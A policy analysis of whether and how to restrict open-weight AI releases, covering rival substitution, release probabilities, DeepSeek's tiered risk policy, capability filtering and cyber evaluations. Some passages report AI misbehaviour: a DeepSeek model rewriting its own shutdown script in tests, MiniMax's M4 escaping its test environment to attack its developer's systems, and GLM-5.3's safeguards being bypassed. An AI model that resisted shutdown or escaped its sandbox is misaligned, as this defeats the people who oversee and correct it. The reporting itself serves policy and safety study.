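They partly mean different things by enforcement. Nobody has proposed a workable way to find every copy of a file downloaded around the world. But a government can inspect its own companies and forbid them to sell access to a model. Airbnb says it runs all the Chinese models it uses only through approved US-based providers. A liability rule for those providers would end that arrangement quickly, without anyone searching Airbnb's computers.

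Companies that run models themselves are harder to check. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, the news agency it owns, that it had substantially retrained a Qwen model and ran it entirely on its own infrastructure. An inspector would need access to the company's systems to find the model, and would then have to show where its weights came from. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi and sells it inside its product Cursor, so many Cursor customers may be using a Chinese model without knowing it. A ban would lose much of its effect if it didn't cover such products.

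A US ban on Kimi would also need a legal basis. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department block information technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 the department used it to ban sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software. Harvard Law Review considers the order a poor basis for restricting Fable, because it targets imports from foreign adversaries and Anthropic is an American exporter. The order fits Kimi, a Chinese model, much better. But the emergency-powers statute behind the order doesn't allow restrictions on "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked Trump's first restrictions on TikTok. Opponents of a ban could argue that the exception also covers freely published weights. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a new statute, but that statute would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

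How well a ban works also depends on its purpose. If officials fear that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, a ban that large companies obey would mostly work even if hobbyists ignored it. A ban would do less against cyberattacks, because the businesses most likely to obey it are the least likely to be attackers. An attacker abroad could run the same weights on rented or stolen hardware, while an American company investigating the attack would have lost a useful tool. Hugging Face needed such a tool in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. The safeguards on leading closed models blocked its analysis of the attack, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

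## Whether other developers would fill the gap

A government that stops Moonshot from publishing its next model gains little if Tencent or Amazon publishes a comparable one a few weeks later. The case for a narrow rule therefore assumes that such a substitution would be slow or unlikely. But when several developers have comparable models and each decides for itself whether to publish, at least one of them will probably do so soon.

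### The chance of at least one release

Suppose that N developers each have a model strong enough to worry a regulator, and that each publishes the weights with probability p, whatever the others do. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one publishes is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table uses four values of N. Three is the number of leading open developers in December 2026, seven is the number of Chinese developers that Remler counted in June, and eleven is the number within six months of the open frontier.

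| Developers (N) | Chance of a release if p is 30% | Highest p that keeps the chance at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 66% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 92% | 1.5% |
| 11 | 98% | 1.0% |

With seven developers, a regulator who wants no more than a 10 percent chance of a release in one round of decisions needs each developer to hold back about 98.5 percent of the time. If the seven face the same choice with four new generations of models in a year, the chance of at least one release that year is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34 percent.

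Some developers are more willing to publish than others. If six each have a 1 percent chance of publishing and a seventh has a 50 percent chance, the average is 8 percent, but the chance of at least one release is 53 percent. If all seven had an 8 percent chance, the chance of at least one release would be 44 percent. For a given average, differences between developers always make a release more likely, because the most willing developer can publish alone. Persuading the six cautious developers to be more cautious would barely change the result.

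### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can publish too often even if all of them want to avoid harm. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, but could also help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one scientist disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, which is enough to make it public.

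The curse comes from honest mistakes. Suppose publishing a model would do one unit of net harm. Each developer estimates the effect, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and publishes if its estimate is positive. A single developer makes that mistake about 16 percent of the time. With three developers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes it is 40 percent, and with seven it is 70 percent. The chance rises even if no developer becomes more reckless, because the most optimistic estimate in a larger group tends to be further from the truth.

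Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members of the group pool their information and vote, or leave the decision to one body. A member who can do neither can treat the others' restraint as evidence against publishing. If six rivals have comparable models and none has published, a seventh developer that considers its own model safe should consider what the six might know that it doesn't. Restraint is harder to interpret among AI companies than among scientists, because a rival may have held back only to sell access to its model.

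Pooling information is also hard when developers measure different things. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They blamed the lack of common standards and said outsiders could not verify whether companies followed their own safety frameworks.

### Orders and norms that affect many developers

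The formula assumes that developers decide independently, but one order from the Chinese government could change the decisions of nine of the eleven. Suppose there is an even chance that Beijing forbids a certain kind of release. If it does, no Chinese developer publishes. If it doesn't, each of seven has a 30 percent chance of publishing. Each developer's overall chance is then 15 percent, and treating the seven as independent would give a 68 percent chance of at least one release. The correct figure is 46 percent, because the chance is 92 percent if Beijing allows the release and zero if it doesn't.

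The order would not bind Amazon or Thinking Machines. If each had a comparable model and an independent 30 percent chance of publishing it, the chance of at least one release would be 51 percent, even if no Chinese developer published one.

A shared norm can have the same effect as an order if developers take it seriously. But if all seven developers rely on the same test and it misses a danger, all seven may publish. In the earlier example, if the developers always made the same errors, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 70 percent back to 16 percent, but each failure would put seven dangerous models online instead of one or two.

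One developer's decision about whether to release a model can also change the incentives for others. When the strongest open developers hold back, a weaker one can become the leader by publishing a model it already has, which makes a first release more likely. Once one developer has published, the others can reasonably say that holding back no longer prevents much, so more releases follow.

### How long a restriction would delay open models

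A restriction that fails to prevent a release may still delay it. If Chinese developers alone had stopped publishing in December 2026, the strongest new open-weight models would have had to come from American developers, whose best open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 84 days further behind the closed models than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was.

Closed models took 84 days to rise from 323 to 337 points last summer, or about five points a month. This figure is not a forecast of when Amazon would replace Moonshot, because it is not based on Amazon's own pace. Amazon would need 84 days to gain the missing 14 points at that rate, but only about six weeks at the ten points a month that closed models gained in the autumn. Amazon might also have a stronger model almost ready, or decide not to publish its next one.

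The open frontier also would not fall to Ergo's level, because Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay online. The frontier would remain at 337 points until someone outside China published a better model. For a regulator, the relevant delay is therefore to models that don't exist yet, and it starts on the day Moonshot would have published its next one.

Ergo also shows how quickly such an estimate can change. On 30 November the best American open-weight model was probably Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. It was 20 points behind Moonshot, or about four months at five points a month. The next day, the estimate fell by more than a month.

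Closed developers could fill the gap fastest, since they only have to upload a model they already have. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro had overtaken Meta's new Muse Wonder on the Intelligence Index. Meta appears to have kept that model closed, but it has released leading models openly before.

#### What withholding one model would have achieved in 2026

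The year's releases offer a more direct way to estimate, for each leading model, how long the public would have waited for another developer to release a comparable one if the original developer had held its model back.

| Model | Weights public | Next comparable open-weight model from another developer | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, April 2026 | A week at most |
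| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | About 44 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | None by 3 December 2026 | At least 29 days |

These waits are accurate only if the rival would have published on the same day anyway. That is a reasonable assumption for MiMo V2.5 Pro, which Xiaomi must have finished before it could react to anything Moonshot did that week. It is less certain for Kimi K3, since Moonshot had several weeks to study GLM-5.2 and a reason to hurry if it wanted the lead back. The table also relies on general rankings, and a model can match another's average score but be much weaker at writing cyberattacks.

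A rule that covers several developers would last longer than these figures suggest. Suppose that after the leader stops, followers reach its level one at a time, s months apart, and each publishes with probability p. On average it takes 1/p followers to get one release, so the expected delay is:

delay = s / p

The ten followers in December were spread over a little less than five months, or about one every two weeks. With a spacing of s = 0.5 months and a probability of p = 0.3 that each follower publishes, the expected delay is 1.7 months. If a rule lowered p to 0.05, the expected delay would be ten months. But the formula assumes an unlimited number of followers. With only ten, there is a 60 percent chance that none of them publishes, and the delay then lasts until a new company catches up or an existing one decides to publish.

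### GLM-5.2 and the June directive

On 13 June 2026, the day after the US government's directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai published GLM-5.2. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this "the market's reply" and note that Z.ai promised customers a model without borders, which they could download and run on their own hardware. Rio de Janeiro's Rio 3.5 followed a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say all three announcements were responses to American policy.

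They offer no evidence about when Z.ai chose its release date. Z.ai cannot have trained a leading model overnight, so the directive can at most have changed the timing or the advertising. Companies often have a finished model ready days or weeks before release, and Z.ai may have moved the date forward when it saw an opportunity. It may equally have planned 13 June all along and rewritten its announcement. Sakana's slogan is better evidence of a response, because it mentions export controls, but it doesn't show why Sakana built the model either.

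Anthropic had also never offered the weights of Fable, so customers lost a hosted service on 12 June, not an open release. Some of them presumably tried GLM-5.2 instead. This is good evidence that a sudden restriction on one supplier creates demand for another, and that a developer outside the regulator's reach will advertise to those customers. It is much weaker evidence about whether Z.ai would publish more if Moonshot had to stop, which is the kind of substitution that matters for a rule on open releases.

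GLM-5.2 was also a poor substitute in cyber capabilities, the field that had worried American officials. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the most recent leading models. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 scored 32 percent on a cyber benchmark and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. In 41 further tasks, the models had to exploit flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable comparison models ran arbitrary code in an average of 20 tasks, while K3 did so in none.

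In June, GLM-5.2 could replace Fable fairly well for legal drafting, but not for attacking a browser. The testers had disabled the external safeguards on the American models, so the public versions would have helped an attacker less than the test scores suggest. Even so, a rule aimed at a particular danger should be judged by how soon another developer would publish a model with the skill that creates it. General rankings can make that wait look shorter than it is.

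### DeepSeek's rules for its own releases

Developers may also restrain themselves. On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy, which set conditions for releasing the weights of its strongest models. It had removed the file by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 based on copies that users had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek is revising the policy or has dropped it.

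DeepSeek opens the document by repeating its commitment to open weights. It then treats the download and the hosted service as separate channels that need separate approval, so a model may be safe enough for DeepSeek's own website and still not for publication. In each channel, DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk:

- **Cyberattacks**, especially large-scale ones.
- **Chemical and biological harm**, including help with designing, obtaining or spreading a weapon.
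- **Harmful manipulation**, such as persuading or deceiving large numbers of people or important decision-makers.
- **Loss of control**, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists three questions that DeepSeek's testers ask in each area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They test every candidate for open release without the filters on DeepSeek's servers.

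A recent test suggests that a company's filters make a large difference to how its model behaves. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of runs with DeepSeek's filters on and 40 percent with them off. Testing only the hosted version would have understated the rate by more than two thirds.

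#### The three tiers

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API. It does this separately in each risk area and ignores the model's overall ranking.

| Tier | Model's level in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
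| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Risk analysis, mitigation, testing without safeguards, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | As for L2, plus a documented safety margin |

For an L2 model, DeepSeek has to prefer mitigations that still work after release, such as changes to the training data, and consider releasing the model in stages. It also has to compare the model with "red lines" from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It may release an L3 model only if this comparison shows that the model is far enough from the red lines.

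DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve every open release in the upper two tiers. It has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, law, policy and the teams that build and run the models. The regular members described all work for DeepSeek, though the company can invite outside experts and says it keeps model evaluators independent of release managers. The policy relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether the committee had refused a release, or how close it came.

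#### How a rival's release can lower the tier

DeepSeek compares its models with whatever else is available, so a model's tier can change even if its weights stay the same. Suppose a new DeepSeek model scores 62 out of 100 on a cyber test.

| Event | Best open-weight score | Best closed score | Tier of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek finishes training | 50 | 60 | L3 |
| A closed developer launches a stronger model | 50 | 70 | L2 |
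| Another open developer publishes a model | 65 | 70 | L1 |

DeepSeek's model could go from the strictest tier to routine evaluation within a few weeks. The scores TechInformed reports show that a small rise in the top open-weight score could be enough. If the policy had applied in July 2026, and GLM-5.2 had been the strongest open-weight model on that benchmark, a DeepSeek model scoring 28 percent would have been in L2. It would have dropped to L1 when Moonshot released K3, which scored 32 percent.

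This is reasonable because the marginal risk of a weaker model is usually small and withholding it would mostly hurt legitimate users. But the final change in the example makes more sense than the one before it. A new closed model with good safeguards gives attackers no weights, yet its launch moves DeepSeek's model out of the tier with the strictest condition.

The policy offers some protection against a series of releases that each add a little danger. 程 reports that DeepSeek has to record both a model's marginal contribution to a danger and its cumulative contribution, along with the severity and likelihood of the harm and the uncertainty about them. Decision-makers choose how much weight to give the cumulative contribution.

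DeepSeek would hold back some models as long as no other developer had published a comparable one. After the first such release, it would be much more likely to publish its own. If all eleven developers near the open frontier followed the same policy, they could keep a dangerous capability out of open models for a long time, but a single developer without such a policy could lead the other ten to stop holding back.

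DeepSeek also gives up the least by keeping its safety promises while it trails. As long as Moonshot publishes stronger models first, most of DeepSeek's models will belong in L1, and the exceptions will be any that lead in one risk area. DeepSeek would face difficult decisions only if it regained the lead, which is also when it would have the most to gain from ignoring its promises. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their business.

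### Removing dangerous skills before release

Moonshot chose to publish its strongest model with weakened cyber skills. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the simulated environments where the model practises tasks, while keeping general coding skills. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company wants to avoid publishing any model that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

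The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This doubled the share of tasks the model failed. But the model's predecessor had scored only 33 percent, so the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Franzen still lists software security among the model's strengths.

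General programming ability probably explains why so much of the skill remained. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what the program does, and that same understanding makes it a useful coding assistant. A developer can leave out examples of attacks much more easily than the understanding that attacks require. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, where more of the skill is specialised knowledge that most customers never need.

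Restoring a model's missing knowledge is harder than removing its refusals. Removing refusals only requires changing how the model responds to requests it already understands, while adding a skill requires collecting suitable material and training the model on it. This may not be a great obstacle for someone modifying K3.1 Pro, since examples of attacks are easy to find online and the model is already good at programming.

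Moonshot's aim is also less demanding than it may sound. The "absolute frontier" presumably includes closed models, so Moonshot can still publish an open-weight model far better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, as long as some closed model is better still. In DeepSeek's terms, Moonshot promises to avoid L3 in cyber capability, but not L2.

Filtering by one developer can still tighten the rule for another. If K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model in a risk area, Moonshot's decision to weaken it there lowers the level at which a DeepSeek model enters L2. A DeepSeek model that scored 85 percent on the same hacking test would need committee approval if compared with the published K3.1 Pro, but not if compared with the stronger version Moonshot chose not to make.

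#### Other developers that held something back

Tencent took similar steps with Hy4. Reuters reported in early November that the company had left out material on making hacking tools and breaking into systems, and had trained the model on defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws. Tencent's own security staff found no sign of increased risk. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba has also announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of its advanced models.

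MiniMax went further with M4, a model with 2.7 trillion weights that it unveiled in early December. The company says it restricted some capabilities in the public version, and will offer them only to a limited number of approved research institutions in China, because of what M4 did in the company's tests. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and that nobody was publicly known to have broken. In the tests, the model also combined several flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems.

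At the start of December, MiniMax's best listed model was 20 points behind Moonshot's on the Progress Index. A regulator who watched only the three leading open developers would have missed MiniMax, which said it had a model with very serious offensive skills. That supports using a larger N in the probability formula. But MiniMax chose not to publish everything it had, which supports a lower p.

Five Chinese developers announced some form of restraint within about six weeks. They may have reached the same conclusion separately as their models got better at hacking, and they may also have been responding to the government. In mid-October, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot announced its filtering about a week later. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*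 (Shen, 2026) had already reported in July that analysts expected stricter regulation because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up so fast. Whatever the cause, the developers' decisions don't look independent, so the simple formula probably overstates the chance that one of them would publish a model with its most dangerous skills intact.

All five, however, still publish weights or say they intend to. They agree with critics that some skills are too dangerous to publish, but differ on which ones.

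### Could a small group agree to hold back?

A few developers can negotiate more easily than many. Three companies need three working relationships between pairs, seven need 21 and eleven need 55. Everyone could also see a violation, unlike in most secret or informal agreements, because weights on Hugging Face are public and researchers would start testing them within hours.

Punishing the violation is much harder. When a company undercuts a price cartel, the other members can lower their own prices until it gives in. If one developer publishes a dangerous model, the others can respond only by publishing theirs, which benefits customers and attackers and does little to the offender. The offender also cannot undo the release by withdrawing the file. The agreement would need another penalty, such as the loss of a deposit or of service from a cloud provider.

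The members would also see only the final step, so they could not tell whether a rival had removed dangerous data or tested its model as thoroughly as it promised. A shared independent tester could help. Concordia AI already partly fills this role in China. It evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro at DeepSeek's request, wrote guidance on open-weight models with Z.ai, and helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses. Several developers can adopt the same outside standard without making promises to one another.

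An agreement among the three leaders to delay open models would attract competition from the fourth. In December 2026, if Moonshot, Tencent and Amazon had held back their next models, DeepSeek and Baidu could have taken the open lead by gaining 17 points. A company in that position would get most of the publicity and new customers that normally go to the leader. To delay open models by six months, the agreement would have to include at least the eleven companies within six months of the open frontier. Members would also have to admit newcomers before they had published anything.

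Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem from the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a release would do one unit of net good, and seven developers with the same errors as before all have to consent. Each would wrongly object 16 percent of the time, so at least one would block the release 70 percent of the time. A majority vote would avoid both kinds of mistake far more often.

#### Competition law

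Competitors who agree not to offer a product may break the law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. An agreement to withhold open weights would deprive customers of free products. It might also raise the price of hosted models, which several of the same companies sell.

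A safety motive is not a sufficient defence in American antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public. Developers have more freedom to share research on dangerous capabilities or to write a technical standard that anyone may adopt, because courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against its harms. Each company can also set its own policy, as DeepSeek did, and the law generally permits companies to reach similar decisions separately.

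A government order would remove most of the legal risk at home and some of it abroad. American buyers once sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for agreeing on prices and limiting exports. The companies replied that Chinese law had required them to, and China's Commerce Ministry supported them. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that American judges did not have to treat the ministry's account as conclusive. But in 2021 an appeals court accepted that Chinese law had required the conduct and dismissed the case out of respect for China's authority over its own companies. Chinese developers could use the same argument in an American court if they limited releases on Beijing's instructions, but not if they had only agreed among themselves.

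#### Rivalry between the United States and China

Any agreement that included both Moonshot and Amazon would also have to hold despite the conflict between their governments. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. Five of them (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai) are among the eleven companies nearest the open frontier. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, one of the alleged victims, so it would be negotiating with companies accused of copying its partner's models.

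The negotiators would have trouble exchanging evidence. To convince Amazon that a model was too dangerous to publish, Moonshot would have to describe what the model could do. That could mean sharing a list of working attacks on common software, which is valuable to an intelligence agency. Amazon would face the same difficulty, and American export rules might prevent it from sharing unpublished technical details with a Chinese company.

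The American and Chinese governments could also each gain if only the other country's developers restricted their releases. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models, foreign businesses that wanted to run models on their own machines would have to turn to Amazon or Thinking Machines. American officials who worry about Chinese influence might welcome that and encourage those two companies to publish more.

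An arrangement among Chinese developers alone would be easier to make. Nine of the eleven companies answer to the same government, which could approve the terms, choose the tester and punish anyone who broke them. The arrangement's effect on the rest of the world would depend largely on Amazon and Thinking Machines, neither of which had published a model near the open frontier before July 2026.

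## What a narrow rule would cost, and what it would prevent

Even a rule that binds only three companies may have large drawbacks. It can affect a great many people, because most users of an open-weight model never deal with its developer.

### From one withheld model to the people who would use it

Alibaba alone decides whether to publish a Qwen model. But by August 2025 other people had published more than 160,000 models derived from Qwen, as well as 140,000 derived from Meta's Llama and 38,000 from Mistral's models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

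A restriction would affect hosts first, because they would have no new models to sell access to. Modifiers would have no newer models to build on, which would also affect their customers, such as the programmers who use Cursor.

Start-ups would pay more if they had to switch to a closed model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares pairs of models by price on cybersecurity tasks that both can solve reliably. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A company running 100,000 such tasks a month would pay $1.25 million for Claude and $28,000 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek could charge the same low price for a closed model, so open weights don't explain the whole difference. But they let other hosts undercut DeepSeek if it raises its price.

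Many academics have no substitute for the strongest open-weight models. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of the US telecommunications agency's 2024 report, noted that Meta expected to own 350,000 H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. A few hundred chips are enough to run Kimi K3 and study how it works, but far too few to train a model like it. Governments would lose research material too, since one of AISI's teams needs open weights for some of its safety work.

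Countries without strong developers have a further reason to want the weights, since the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that a foreign government can cut off access to a hosted model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Malaysia described Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", and that Southeast Asia's main regional models mix American and Chinese base models to avoid depending on either country.

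Sharma also thinks this control is easy to overestimate. A government can keep the weights it has, but it depends on the developer for the next version and often needs foreign chips and cloud services to run the current one. Malaysia's "sovereign" AI of 2025 was DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, and the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Such countries would be especially vulnerable to a rule that stopped new releases.

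However, the rule would not take away models people already have. If Moonshot had been unable to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, its users would still have had Kimi K3. They would have lost only the improvement between the two models, for as long as no other developer published something comparable. That loss is much smaller than the number of derived models suggests. If a rival quickly published a comparable model, users would lose little, but the rule would also prevent little.

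### What buyers would have left

Lambert counts four substantial providers of strong closed models. If the leading open developers could not publish their weights, a buyer who wanted a model near the frontier could buy from those four or from Moonshot, Tencent and the others through their own services. Moonshot would still be a competitor, but no other company could host its model at a lower price, and a bank that refuses to send documents to Beijing could not use it.

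Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the best-known protest against such a rule, an open letter dated 24 July 2026 that Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories argue that open weights let an organisation use a cheap, specialised model for most jobs and pay frontier prices only for the hardest. They also expect more competition among model developers, cloud providers, chip makers and applications, and they want customers to be able to change supplier without losing what they have built.

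On security, the signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models. Closed models can also be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if everyone depends on a few of them, one failure affects everyone. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a prohibition, and instead ask for public support with computing and datasets, and for targeted action against unlawful copying.

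Most of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips for running models. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten host models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that build on open models. DoorDash and Pinterest are potential buyers. Amazon was also about four months from publishing Ergo. Signatories, including Mozilla and Lambert's publication, Interconnects, also produce some of the commentary on open models.

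Google and OpenAI also signed, although both mainly sell closed models. Their support is therefore better evidence than Nvidia's that the argument has merit. But signing required little of them, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish anything.

NTIA was more doubtful about competition, warning that open weights could make the market look more competitive while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. A company might publish a model to make its own technology the standard, benefit from other people's free improvements, and later stop publishing. NTIA expected open weights to have little effect on competition among developers of advanced models, but a larger effect among companies that build products on those models.

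The first half of that forecast now looks wrong. NTIA made it before DeepSeek-R1 came out, and in August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google in requests on OpenRouter. But the warning about appearances still applies, because thousands of publishers depend on a few developers for their base models. NTIA also feared a "monoculture", in which many products share one model's faults, and pointed out that a single very popular open-weight model could cause one. Qwen, which had 160,000 derivatives by 2025, is an obvious candidate.

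### Amodei's reply to the letter

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement on the company's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

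Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain lasting military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. The worst case may be a model trained in secret for the Chinese army.

He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. Here he thinks open weights may well be riskier, whichever country they come from. But forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He supports three other measures:

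- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling and other ways around the controls. Amodei argues that stronger models need more computing power, and that China can't make enough chips to overtake American developers.
- Governments should deter distillation on an industrial scale. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it.
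- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. Amodei thinks this is possible, at least for biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too.

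He agrees with much of the letter, including its points about access and customers' control. He disputes the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expects wide access to help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even in an emergency. He wants tests to settle such questions, and says they may also show that developers can make open-weight models safer, for instance with the modular training that Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched.

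All three measures would also help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Testing would apply to Anthropic too, but a closed model with good filters is more likely to pass than the same model without them. Anthropic was then preparing to go public and charging premium prices that free models threaten. But Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese models, which would protect Anthropic's sales more directly than any of these measures.

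### Do open weights discourage investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and co-author of the proposal to regulate AI companies by their spending, argues that open-weight models slow AI progress by discouraging investment in new frontier models. In a post about Kimi K3, he called them "inherently decelerationist". Scientific American reports that he also warned of "full AI communism", by which he means that the state will end up providing AI as a public service if private companies can't earn a return on new models.

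Suppose a closed model costs $600 million to train and earns $150 million a month after running costs, until a free model matches it. The developer needs a four-month lead to break even. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models lagged by four months on average in early 2026. If the lag fell to two months, the developer would recover only half the training cost and might not train the next model.

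Stout replies that if customers keep paying for the best model, free ones are no great threat, and if they switch, they have decided that the difference isn't worth the price, which is ordinary competition. He also points to Linux, a free operating system that reproduces many functions of Windows. Companies kept investing in software after it appeared. Linux became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing, and companies earned their money from the products around it.

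Stout's second reply is stronger than his first. People can value an invention highly and still get less of it if others copy it too soon, which is why patents exist. So Ball can consistently hold that frontier models are valuable and that free copies will reduce the number of them. Whether he is right depends on how fast customers leave once a free model catches up. So far they seem slow to leave. Axios reports that businesses were still paying Anthropic's premium prices in July, and that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Nobody knows how much more investors would have put in without competition from open models.

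Slower investment is also a drawback only to people who want faster progress. In the same week as Amodei's reply, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, joined by Anthropic, asked the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. If Ball is right, some of them might see slower investment as a reason to favour open weights.

Ball became OpenAI's head of strategic futures before he wrote the post, and OpenAI would gain if its free competitors were weaker. Lambert mentions this but adds that Ball personally supports open models. OpenAI also signed the letter against restricting them.

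### What open-weight models can do in a cyberattack

The best public evidence about dangerous skills is about cyberattacks. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

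One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to above 40 percent. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-defended one, because it had no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a route to the goal. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has given it initial access.

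GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, is a more serious case. It led Epoch AI's October cyber tests. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, but the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the release significantly strengthens malicious actors, but accept that defenders can benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, which does not, had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

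*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, the model needed as little as 12 hours to turn unshipped fixes into a working attack.

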